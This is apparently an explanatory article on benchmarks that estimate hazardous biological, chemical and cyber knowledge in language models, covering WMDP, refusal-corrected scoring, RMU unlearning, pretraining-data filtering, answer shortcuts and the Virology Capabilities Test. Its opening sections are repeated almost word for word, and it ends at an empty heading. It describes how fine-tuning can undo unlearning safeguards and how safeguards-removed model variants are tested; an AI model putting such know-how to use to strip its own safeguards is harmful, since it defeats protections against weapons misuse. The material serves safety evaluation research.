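# Proxy benchmarks for hazardous knowledge in language models, and how refusal affects their scores

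## Hazardous knowledge, proxy questions and refusal

Language models learn to predict text from enormous collections that include textbooks, research papers and technical forums. Some of what they learn is hazardous knowledge, which would help someone build or use a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Developers and outside evaluators try to measure this knowledge before a model goes on sale, because the result helps determine what safeguards the model needs. A proxy benchmark for hazardous knowledge is a fixed set of questions about biology, chemistry or computer security that researchers use to estimate how much a model could help someone make or use such a weapon.

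The scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. The questions are proxies for the dangerous ones, so a high score is only indirect evidence of danger. Developers also train many models to refuse dangerous requests, or add filters, so a low score can reflect either a lack of knowledge or a refusal to answer.

### Why the questions are proxies

Testing for hazardous knowledge directly, by asking a model for a weapon recipe and having specialists check it, would require an answer key that is itself the recipe. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper behind a widely used public question set, that a dataset of sensitive information would itself make attackers more capable. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for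 AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) that evaluators share private datasets only with developers, other evaluators and national security bodies that need them for a decision.

Asking a model for a weapon recipe is also a poor way to measure its hazardous knowledge. The request covers one route to one weapon, and as Li and colleagues point out, failure on a few routes does not guarantee that a model is safe on the others. A model with any safety training will probably refuse, so the evaluator learns nothing about what the model knows.

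Researchers therefore ask about related knowledge instead. Li and colleagues look for questions about a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the hazardous knowledge. Similarly, a piano teacher who may not ask to hear a certain sonata could ask a new pupil for scales (a precursor), another sonata by the same composer (a neighbour) or the left hand alone (a component). A pupil who stumbles over scales almost certainly cannot play the sonata, but playing them perfectly does not show that the pupil can. Li and colleagues interpret their scores the same way. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

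A low score on a proxy benchmark suggests that a model lacks hazardous knowledge only if the model attempted the questions. A model that refuses to answer can also score low, even if it has the knowledge.

### Knowledge, willingness and delivered help

A test can therefore measure three quantities. Knowledge is what the model can answer correctly when nothing restricts its answers. Willingness is how much of that knowledge it will share, given its developer's training. Delivered help is what reaches a user of the released product after any filtering.

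An invented example shows how much these can differ. A bookseller offers an app built on a language model that knows the plots of thousands of detective novels. Customers hate spoilers, so the developer trains the model to decline questions about endings, and the bookseller adds a filter that blocks most replies that name a culprit. An evaluator tests the model before this training, the model after it, and the trained model with the filter. Each version gets the same 100 questions, which ask who committed the crime and list four suspects.

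| Version | Questions answered | Correct answers | Score over all 100 | Score over answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training, no filter | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| Refusal training, no filter | 40 | 36 | 36% | 90% |
| The app as customers use it | 10 | 9 | 9% | 90% |

The model's knowledge of the endings is the same in every row. An evaluator who had access only to the app would report 9%, which is lower than the score expected from blind guessing, and might conclude that the model knew almost nothing about these books. But a customer looking for spoilers does get only nine right answers, and the 90% in the top row would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how well the app withholds the endings.

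The last column is the refusal-corrected score, which is the model's accuracy on only the questions it answered. It recovers the true 90% here because I made the refused questions exactly as hard as the rest. In a real benchmark, the refused questions may be harder or easier.

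## Hazardous knowledge, proxy questions and refusal

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, including textbooks, research papers and technical forums. Some of what they learn is hazardous knowledge, which would help someone build or use a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. A proxy benchmark for hazardous knowledge is a fixed set of questions about biology, chemistry or computer security that researchers ask a model to estimate how much it could help such a person. Developers and outside evaluators try to measure hazardous knowledge before a model goes on sale, because the result affects what safeguards the model needs.

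Scores on these benchmarks are hard to interpret. The questions are proxies for dangerous ones, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a model is dangerous. Developers also train many models to decline dangerous requests, or put filters around them, so a low score can reflect either a lack of knowledge or a refusal to answer.

### Why the questions are proxies

If evaluators tested a model by asking for a weapon recipe and having specialists check it, they would need an answer key, which would be the recipe. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper behind a widely used public question set, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that a dataset of sensitive information would make attackers more capable. Such a dataset would pose an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. In its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), the Frontier Model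 Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises that evaluators generally share private datasets only with developers, other evaluators and national security bodies that need them for a decision.

Asking a model for a weapon recipe is also a poor way to measure its hazardous knowledge. The request covers one route to one weapon, and as Li and colleagues point out, a model that fails on a few routes may still be unsafe on others. A model with safety training will probably refuse, so the evaluator learns nothing about what it knows.

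Li and colleagues test for hazardous knowledge indirectly, using questions about a precursor, a neighbour or a component of it. Similarly, a piano teacher who may not ask a new pupil to play a certain sonata could ask for scales (a precursor), another sonata by the same composer (a neighbour) or the left hand alone (a component). A pupil who stumbles over scales almost certainly cannot play the sonata, but one who plays them perfectly may not be able to play it either. Li and colleagues interpret their scores in the same way. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

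A low score on a proxy benchmark suggests that a model lacks hazardous knowledge only if the model tried to answer the questions. A model that refuses to answer can also score low, even if it has the knowledge.

### Knowledge, willingness and delivered help

A test can therefore measure three quantities. Knowledge is what the model can answer correctly when nothing restricts its answers. Willingness is how much of that knowledge it provides after its developer's training. Delivered help is what a user of the released product receives after any filters are applied.

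An invented example shows how much these can differ. A bookseller offers an app whose language model has learned the plots of thousands of detective novels. Customers hate spoilers, so the developer trains the model to decline questions about endings, and the bookseller adds a filter that stops most replies that name a culprit. An evaluator gives three versions the same 100 "who did it?" questions, each with four listed suspects.

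| Version | Questions answered | Correct answers | Score over all 100 | Score over answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training, no filter | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| Refusal training, no filter | 40 | 36 | 36% | 90% |
| The app as customers use it | 10 | 9 | 9% | 90% |

The model's knowledge of the endings is the same in every row. An evaluator with access only to the app would report 9%, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing, and might conclude that the model had learned almost nothing about these books. But a customer looking for spoilers does get only nine right answers, so the 90% in the top row would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how well the app withholds spoilers.

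The last column is the refusal-corrected score, which is the model's accuracy on only the questions it answered. It recovers the true 90% here because the invented refusals are spread evenly across easy and hard questions, but real refusals may not be. The score also does not show what customers receive. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio gives the same caution about its own refusal-corrected figures in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

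Which quantity matters depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards has to measure its hazardous knowledge. Someone checking whether the safeguards work has to measure the model's willingness to help and the help it delivers, both of which can change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

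### How evaluators score the answers

Most proxy benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, partly because a computer can mark them. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The evaluator writes out the question, lists the options as A, B, C and D, and ends with "Answer:". Of the four letters, the one with the highest probability of coming next counts as the model's choice. Li and colleagues score their questions this way.

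Plain accuracy ignores how confident a model is in its answer. If a model gives B a probability of 0.38, D 0.30, A 0.20 and C 0.12, the evaluator records B. If B is right, the model gets one point, the same as if it had given B a probability of 0.95. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) notes that the probability of the correct answer can therefore rise steadily during training while the score stays the same until that probability exceeds the others.

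A variant leaves out the letters and scores the full text of each option. The evaluator adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the answer in turn:

log p(answer | question) = Σⱼ log p(tokenⱼ | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

Every extra token lowers this sum, so short answers have an unfair advantage. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, corrects for this by normalising scores by length. Researchers still study the choice between letters and full text, and *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares the two methods across 22 language models.

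Reading a model's answer from its probabilities always yields an answer. Even if the most likely next word is "Sorry", one of the four letters still has a higher probability than the other three, and the evaluator records that letter. Refusal training may distort those probabilities, but the model has no way to decline. The method requires access to the probabilities, though, and companies that sell access to a closed model often withhold them. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* uses probabilities for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and generated text for closed ones. When a model writes its reply, it can refuse, and a filter can block the reply. The same questions may then measure something close to knowledge in an open-weight model, but a mixture of knowledge and willingness to answer in a closed one.

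With four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a model that knows 40% of the material scores 55%. On a test of 100 questions, luck typically moves a pure guesser's score four or five points either way, so a score of 30% is very weak evidence of knowledge. The formula is a simplification, because a model may rule out two options and guess between the others, or use a shortcut, which is a feature of the wording or the options that reveals the answer. A refusal normally earns zero, so a score far below 25% suggests refusals or a fault in the test more than ignorance.

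Other question formats reduce the score a model can get by guessing. In its 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio used questions where the model must select every correct statement and no others. Five statements allow 32 selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. The same assessment included an open-ended format, where the model answers in its own words and a grader checks the answer against a list of points it must and must not contain. Guessing earns almost nothing in this format, but grading requires either a specialist's time or a second language model, which will sometimes make mistakes.

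### Where refusals come from

For these tests, a refusal is any outcome in which the user does not get the substance of what they asked for because the model declined or a separate filter blocked the exchange.

A model-level refusal is one the model itself writes. After the initial training on text, developers train the model on examples of the replies they want, including refusals. They then reward it for replies preferred by people or by other AI systems working from written principles. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) observes that such training changes surface behaviour but not the underlying capabilities, so in the terms used above, it lowers willingness, not knowledge. The Forum puts attempts to lower knowledge in a separate category. These include removing hazardous documents from the training text and unlearning, which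 is further training that aims to remove knowledge the model already has.

A system-level block comes from outside the model. A separate classifier reads the user's message, the model's reply or both, estimates how likely the content is to be harmful, and stops the exchange if the estimate is too high. The model may have written a complete and correct answer that nobody sees. These classifiers miss some harmful content and block some harmless content, and the Frontier Model Forum lists the blocking of legitimate scientific questions among their drawbacks. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, whether the model or the classifier does it. Developers commonly combine trained refusals with system-level blocks. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI listed trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection work as protections against cyber abuse.

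An evaluator can often tell when an answer has been blocked or refused. If a filter blocks it, the interface used to send questions may return a code saying so, and *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) checks for that code before anyone grades the text. Written refusals take more judgement to identify. SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 test version sometimes said it could not help and then gave part of the answer anyway, so a search for apologetic phrases would have miscounted those responses.

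### Test versions with the safeguards off

A low score from a finished product is ambiguous, so evaluators ask developers for versions with fewer safeguards. A classifiers-off variant has no filters but keeps its refusal training. A safeguards-removed variant has neither, and developers do not release it. SecureBio calls this variant "railfree", and many developers call it "helpful-only". These two variants and the production version correspond to the three rows of the bookseller's table.

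A model may still refuse a task after its developer has switched off the filters. OpenAI disabled its biological filters for SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, but the intended launch version refused outright a task about evading the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. The variant of the same model with safeguards removed set a new high score on that task. An evaluator with access only to the launch version would have learned nothing about that ability.

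The practice now has some official backing. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, commit to giving evaluation teams access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". They also commit to enough engineering effort to catch refusals that could make capability estimates too low. Outsiders cannot make a helpful-only version of a closed model themselves, so if the developer offers none, they have to use a classifiers-off variant and correct for refusals as best they can.

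The opposite risk with results obtained this way is that readers will think they describe the product. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with cyber safeguards off, and states in the abstract that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment.

### Knowledge questions among other tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed developers' published model reports and found that automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It says developers rely on these questions so heavily because no other kind of test allows easy numerical comparison over time and between companies.

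Correct answers to questions don't show that a model can help someone do harm, so evaluators have built other tests. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, say their group has moved from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Practical tasks give a model tools and a job to finish, such as writing the code that runs a laboratory robot. Refusal tests record whether a model supplies the substance of a request, but not whether the content is correct. Trials with people measure uplift, which is how much better participants perform a task with a model's help than without it. These trials come closest to measuring whether a model helps people do harm, but Marshall and colleagues describe them as too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests that evaluators can run on every new model.

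## The WMDP benchmark: public questions standing in for dangerous ones

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues released in March 2024. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry, each with four options. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI developed it with academics and technical consultants, at a cost of more than $200,000.

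Most earlier tests of hazardous knowledge were private, so outside researchers could not run them to compare models or check whether a safeguard had worked. Li and colleagues wanted a test that anyone could run to measure hazardous knowledge and find out whether unlearning removes it.

Li and colleagues first announced a total of 4,157 questions, and some documentation still gives that figure. *WMDP*, a help page for a program that runs benchmarks, lists the original set as 1,520 biology, 2,225 cyber and 412 chemistry questions. The team replaced the files on 23 April 2024. In its notes, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the team explains that some cyber questions were too long to run conveniently with the rest. Some biology questions had too little potential for misuse, as people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had pointed out.

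The revision removed 247 questions from the biology set, about one in six. At least two experts from different organisations had checked every question before the launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32*, so specialists evidently disagree about which facts are close enough to dangerous knowledge to serve as proxies for it. Scores from before and after the revision come from somewhat different tests.

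### From threat models to questions

The question writers began with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how someone might carry out an attack with a language model's help. The biology account runs from choosing an agent, through designing, building and testing it, to releasing it. The cyber account runs from gathering information about a target to keeping control of the target's computers. For each stage, the writers worked out what an attacker would need to know, then wrote questions about closely related knowledge.

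The paper illustrates "close" with an example from each field. In biology, published research on making existing pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to designing new ones, so a model that knows nothing of that research is unlikely to be much help with a new pathogen. In chemistry, one topic can include both harmless and highly sensitive questions, and the benchmark uses questions near the boundary between them. In computer security, an attack program has several components, such as a trigger and a way of spreading, and the benchmark has separate questions on each.

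Li and colleagues' view that a low score is better evidence than a high one is most convincing for questions about precursors, because advanced work requires the groundwork. It is less convincing for questions about neighbouring topics, because a model could answer dangerous questions correctly without being able to answer related ones. A model trained in the ordinary way is unlikely to fail hundreds of neighbouring questions and still answer the dangerous ones correctly, but a developer could produce such a model by deliberately removing only the tested material.

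Coverage is also uneven. About 1,240 of the 1,987 cyber questions are about finding weaknesses and building attacks, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest stage in many cases, and only 20 are about gathering information on a target. Nearly 900 cyber questions ask a model to interpret program code or network traffic, so the cyber score reflects technical skill as much as factual knowledge. In biology, the question writers left out some areas as too sensitive for a public test, and they covered the release of pathogens only through questions on historical attacks. The public set therefore has the fewest questions in some of the areas where knowledge would be most dangerous. Experts also screened the questions, and lawyers reviewed them under US export-control rules.

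A common objection to this approach is that materials, equipment and laboratory skill hold attackers back more than lack of knowledge does. Li and colleagues reply that automation and outsourced laboratory work may weaken those barriers, and that some knowledge helps people get past them. They add that knowledge of a worse threat increases the expected damage even if the barriers remain. These are reasons to measure knowledge, but they do not establish how much added risk a given WMDP score indicates.

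### Removing the knowledge with RMU

Li and colleagues used WMDP to test an unlearning method they developed, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU is designed to make these numbers useless when the text concerns hazardous subjects and to leave them unchanged otherwise.

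The method continues a model's training on two collections of text. The "forget" texts are biology papers, including those behind the WMDP questions, and passages about offensive hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. The "retain" texts are Wikipedia articles. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = average over forget tokens of ‖new(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain tokens of ‖new(t) − old(t)‖²

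In this formula, new(t) is the activations of token t at one chosen layer of the model in training, and old(t) is the original model's activations at the same layer. The direction u is random but fixed, and c sets how far the activations should move along it. The first term is small when every hazardous token produces the same meaningless activations. The second term, weighted by α, is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as before. The team kept the WMDP questions out of the training, so RMU could not lower the score by training a model to fail particular questions.

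CUT, an earlier version of RMU, steered a model's activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. The team then found that the direction of the steering made little difference. CUT worked because it made the activations larger, which left later layers unable to process them. RMU therefore uses a random direction.

The team applied RMU to three open-weight models that were strong for their size at the time. The table gives their scores before and after, in percent. "General knowledge" refers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects include virology.

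| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | General knowledge | Ordinary virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

These were good results for 2024, far better than those of the three older methods the team tried on Zephyr-7B. The older method that lowered the biology score most, to 43.8%, also reduced general knowledge to 51.2%. RMU brought biology close to the 25% expected from guessing and lowered general knowledge by only one point. The team had chosen not to unlearn chemistry because it doubted that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. Zephyr-7B's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%, which also indicates that RMU had not simply damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice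 questions.

However, Zephyr-7B's score in ordinary virology fell to the level of guessing, and its score in ordinary computer security fell from 65% to 45%. Virology is only one of 57 subjects, so a model can lose all of it without much effect on the general average. College biology suffered less, falling from 68.1% to 63.2%. Li and colleagues attributed the damage to using Wikipedia as the text to retain, which gave the method no information about how to tell harmless virology from hazardous virology. They had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked less well with them, apparently because models relearned some of the unwanted material from such similar text. They suggested that developers could give the original model to approved users, such as virologists.

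### The test with 122 withheld questions

While writing WMDP, Li and colleagues identified 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information and kept them private. They later tested Zephyr-7B on these questions, before and after RMU, to check whether the public questions work as a proxy. Both times, the model's accuracy was similar on the private and public biology questions, and they concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

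RMU lowered scores on both the public and the private questions, even though the team had trained on neither set. This answers the worry that removing the sensitive questions had left only a quiz on harmless facts, which a model could fail while still knowing the dangerous ones. In that case, RMU might have lowered the public score and left the private one high.

The experiment was small, however. Chance typically moves a score on 122 questions by about four points either way, so two similar scores could hide a real difference of about eight points. The experiment also covered only biology and two versions of one model. Both question sets came from the same project and used the same format, so a model that had learned to recognise the question writers' habits would do well on both.

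The bigger difficulty is that RMU affects more than the knowledge it targets. It also reduced Zephyr-7B's score in ordinary virology to the level of guessing, though a student virology exam does not measure bioweapons knowledge. When one intervention removes knowledge of a whole area of biology, scores will fall on every test in that area, whether or not the tests measure the same thing. Stronger evidence would come from giving the public and private questions to many models with different training and checking whether the models that do well on one set also do well on the other.

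Li and colleagues also say this experiment demonstrates that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. It does not show that, because it measured only answers to questions. It supports the narrower claim that screening out the most sensitive biology questions did not noticeably change what the remaining ones measure, at least for one small model.

### Absent or hidden knowledge

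A model that scores 31% after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it without using it in its answers. Li and colleagues noted that an unlearned model might still hold hazardous knowledge but refuse to answer. Because they read the answers from the model's probabilities, an explicit refusal could not lower the score. But a change inside the model that kept the knowledge from affecting those probabilities would produce the same score as losing the knowledge.

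They therefore looked for the knowledge inside the model with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the correct option from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. They trained a probe at every layer on half the biology and cyber questions and tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated attack on two prompts. It quickly overcame the original Yi-34B's refusals but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version.

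A linear probe can find only information that a weighted sum can read, so its failure does not prove that the information is gone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also found that further training on the cyber forget texts brought the cyber score back, although the model could have learned the material afresh from those texts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, summarise later work as showing that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo safeguards of this general kind.

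The forget texts give another reason to doubt that RMU removed specific facts. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, searches them for the longer words in each correct WMDP answer. At least one appears for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions, and many of the matches are coincidental. The check is crude, because an answer that is a number or a short command may have no long words to find. But it suggests that models learn many of the cyber answers from other sources. If RMU had deleted only what the forget texts contain, a fair part of the cyber score should have survived. Zephyr-7B's cyber score fell to 28.2%, so RMU probably disrupted the processing of computer-security text in general.

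### Answering without the question

Another problem with WMDP, unrelated to unlearning, is that a model can answer many of its biology questions correctly without reading them.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark. Right answers are often longer because question writers need extra words to make them strictly true. The team then gave three larger models only the answer options. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, about twice the rate expected from guessing. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions; if they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

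Because WMDP is public, the models might have seen it in training and remembered the answers. The team guarded against this by including Llama 3.3 70B, whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP was released. Llama scored highest of the three models.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be using relevant knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a list containing Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which takes no relevant knowledge. Or it might work out that the missing question was probably about recycling, and use what it knows about recycling to choose the can. Similarly, a model that knows enough virology can sometimes see that only one of four statements is true, whatever the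 question was.

O'Brien and colleagues made two repaired versions of the biology set. WMDP-Bio Robust drops the 405 questions that all three models had answered blind, leaving 868. WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze keeps 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options. The evaluator scores the full text of each answer separately and adjusts for length, so the options never appear side by side and the model cannot pick out the odd one. The test is still easier than an open-ended one because the model does not have to produce its own answer.

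Scores fell on both versions for every model the team tried. The table shows five of them, in percent.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | Robust (868) | Verified Cloze (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3 | 86.7 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0 | 79.5 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
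| O'Brien and colleagues' own model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |

The drop from the full set to the Robust set somewhat overstates the effect of shortcuts, because removing questions that other models get right tends to leave harder ones, even if those models answered from knowledge. The drop to Verified Cloze is much larger, up to 26 points, and changes the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B leads Tulu-3 8B when the options are visible but trails it when they are not. Gemma-3 4B is eight points ahead of O'Brien and colleagues' own model on the full set but level with it on Verified Cloze. Small differences between models on the original WMDP-Bio are therefore weak evidence of which one has more hazardous knowledge.

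### Models that never learned the material

To find out how a model without hazardous knowledge scores on WMDP, researchers need one that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data for some models and left the data unfiltered for one.

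The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 of the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The strong version removed every flagged document, around 8% of the main training data. The weak version did the same until the final phase of training, when a second classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Every filter the team tried added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

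These are the results from the paper's comparison of all its filters, in percent:

| Training data | Robust | Verified Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

On Verified Cloze, both filtered models scored near chance, and the weak filter barely affected general knowledge. A low score can also mean that a model is unused to multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the filter removed examples of them. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 more multiple-choice items, screened to exclude biological threats. Both gained about two points on the Robust questions, but the gap of roughly ten points between them remained, so the filtered model scored lower because it lacked knowledge rather than practice with the format.

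The filtered models still scored about ten points above chance on the Robust questions, although they were at chance on Verified Cloze. They may have kept enough general biology to rule out some wrong options when all four were shown, or the Robust set may still contain shortcuts. A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports the second explanation. They added false rewrites of the WMDP forget papers to the training data of some filtered models, hoping to make the models' lack of hazardous knowledge more durable. This often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. False statements should not teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that text that resembled biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

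The 405 shortcut questions still have some value. In a separate breakdown by question type, the unfiltered model got 73.3% of them right and the strongly filtered model 49.1%, a drop of 24 points that is nearly three times the drop on the Robust questions. If these questions tested only the ability to spot long or odd-looking answers, removing biology papers from the training data should have made little difference. Many of them seem to test both knowledge and guesswork, and the repaired set leaves them out along with the questions that test no knowledge.

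The same breakdown provides a reference point for unlearning. The filtered models scored 40% and 41% on all 1,273 questions, so a model that lacks most of the relevant knowledge can still reach about 40% on WMDP-Bio. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after RMU, which is also below the 46% that anyone could get by choosing the longest option. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that RMU removed more than facts, since a merely ignorant model could still have used the shortcuts. A score close to 25% on this test may be a sign of interference with the model's processing rather than ignorance.

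The team also tested whether further training would undo the effects of filtering. Training on unrelated text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as expected if there was no hidden knowledge to recover. The filtering also withstood 10,000 steps of training on the WMDP forget papers, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is still not much training in absolute terms, and that good data on dangerous subjects may be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing time.

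Filtering reduces what a model knows but not its ability to use information it is given. Researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore provide help that its WMDP score does not reflect. But a person with the same tool could find the same papers, so the model may add little.

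The result also depends on how closely the filter matched the test. The filter's list of terms came from the WMDP forget papers, a collection that includes the sources of the WMDP questions. The experiment shows that a filter aimed at that literature removes the knowledge that WMDP-Bio measures. No WMDP score can show whether the filter would also remove hazardous knowledge that the benchmark leaves out. The models were also small and weaker than others of their size, as the previous table shows.

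### WMDP in 2026

Developers still use WMDP. xAI, which makes the Grok models, named it in a draft risk framework (xAI, 2025) and again in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports scores of 90.9% on biology and 87.3% on chemistry, compared with 82.2% and 64.7% for GPT-4, the strongest model in Li and colleagues' 2024 results. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, also lists WMDP, alongside several other biology tests.

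xAI measured the Grok 4.5 scores with no safeguards in place, so they are estimates of knowledge. With all its safeguards on, the same model correctly refused 97.9% of the dangerous biology queries in one of xAI's internal tests. The model card describes WMDP as covering "operationally sensitive" knowledge, which is misleading, since Li and colleagues removed the questions that they judged sensitive.

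WMDP also remains a standard test in unlearning research. The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* page on Hugging Face showed about 25,700 downloads of the questions in mid-2026. But researchers no longer use "unlearning" only to mean removing knowledge. *ICCU* (2026) tests a method based on refusal rules and describes WMDP as measuring whether a model can be prevented from disclosing dangerous information. Such a method may make a model safer to offer to the public, but if it lowers the WMDP score, it does so by making the model less willing to answer, and the knowledge may be fully intact.

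The strongest models have little room left to improve on WMDP. Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% on the biology questions, missing only about 116. At the low end, always choosing the longest option earns 46%. By Li and colleagues' reasoning, a score as high as Grok 4.5's gives no reassurance, but it does not show that the model is dangerous either. xAI judges Grok 4.5's dual-use knowledge to be "solid but sub-threshold". WMDP can support "solid", but evidence for "sub-threshold" has to come from harder tests, such as those that ask a model to find out why a laboratory experiment has failed.

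## The Virology Capabilities Test: models scored against experts

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Götting and colleagues, mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, published it in April 2025. The working virologists they tested scored about half as well as o3, a model OpenAI had just released.

### Questions from the laboratory

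Each question describes an experiment, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. In Chow's TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Donoughe describes a typical question, in which a researcher has been growing a certain virus in a certain type of cell, has some information about what has gone wrong, and wants to know the most likely cause. An image accompanies 221 of the questions, because virologists often judge results by eye. The other 101 are text only.

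The team wanted to measure tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job or from colleagues and seldom write down. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes it as shared in lab meetings and hallway conversations. A written test can capture only the part that people can put into words, such as a virologist's explanation of why a culture died, and a model can match that explanation without any laboratory experience. VCT therefore covers advice about laboratory work but not manual skill.

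SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. By SecureBio's count, 68 of them submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, gives the number of virologists as 57, perhaps because some contributors' questions did not pass these checks.

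The team also left out general molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining material mostly covers components, in the sense that Li and colleagues used for WMDP, meaning methods that are used in vaccine research but would also help someone make a weapon.

### Why guessing rarely works

VCT questions normally require a model to select every true statement and no others. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used biology benchmarks in this format, reports four to ten statements per question. A blind guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being correct with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. Spotting one suspicious option is often enough to answer a WMDP question, but on VCT the model gets no credit unless it also judges the other statements correctly.

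The format also affects how to read the scores. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent of one another, its chance of getting a question with *n* statements entirely right is

P(question right) = *p*ⁿ

Suppose every question had five statements. Someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would score about 22%, close to the virologists' average. Someone who judged 85% correctly would score about 44%, close to o3, and someone who judged 91% correctly would score about 62%, roughly what the best models reached in late 2026. These figures are rough because real mistakes are not independent, but they show that a score of 22% is better than it looks and that doubling the score does not require twice the knowledge. In this example, o3 makes 15 mistakes per 100 statements and the virologists make 26.

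### The expert baseline

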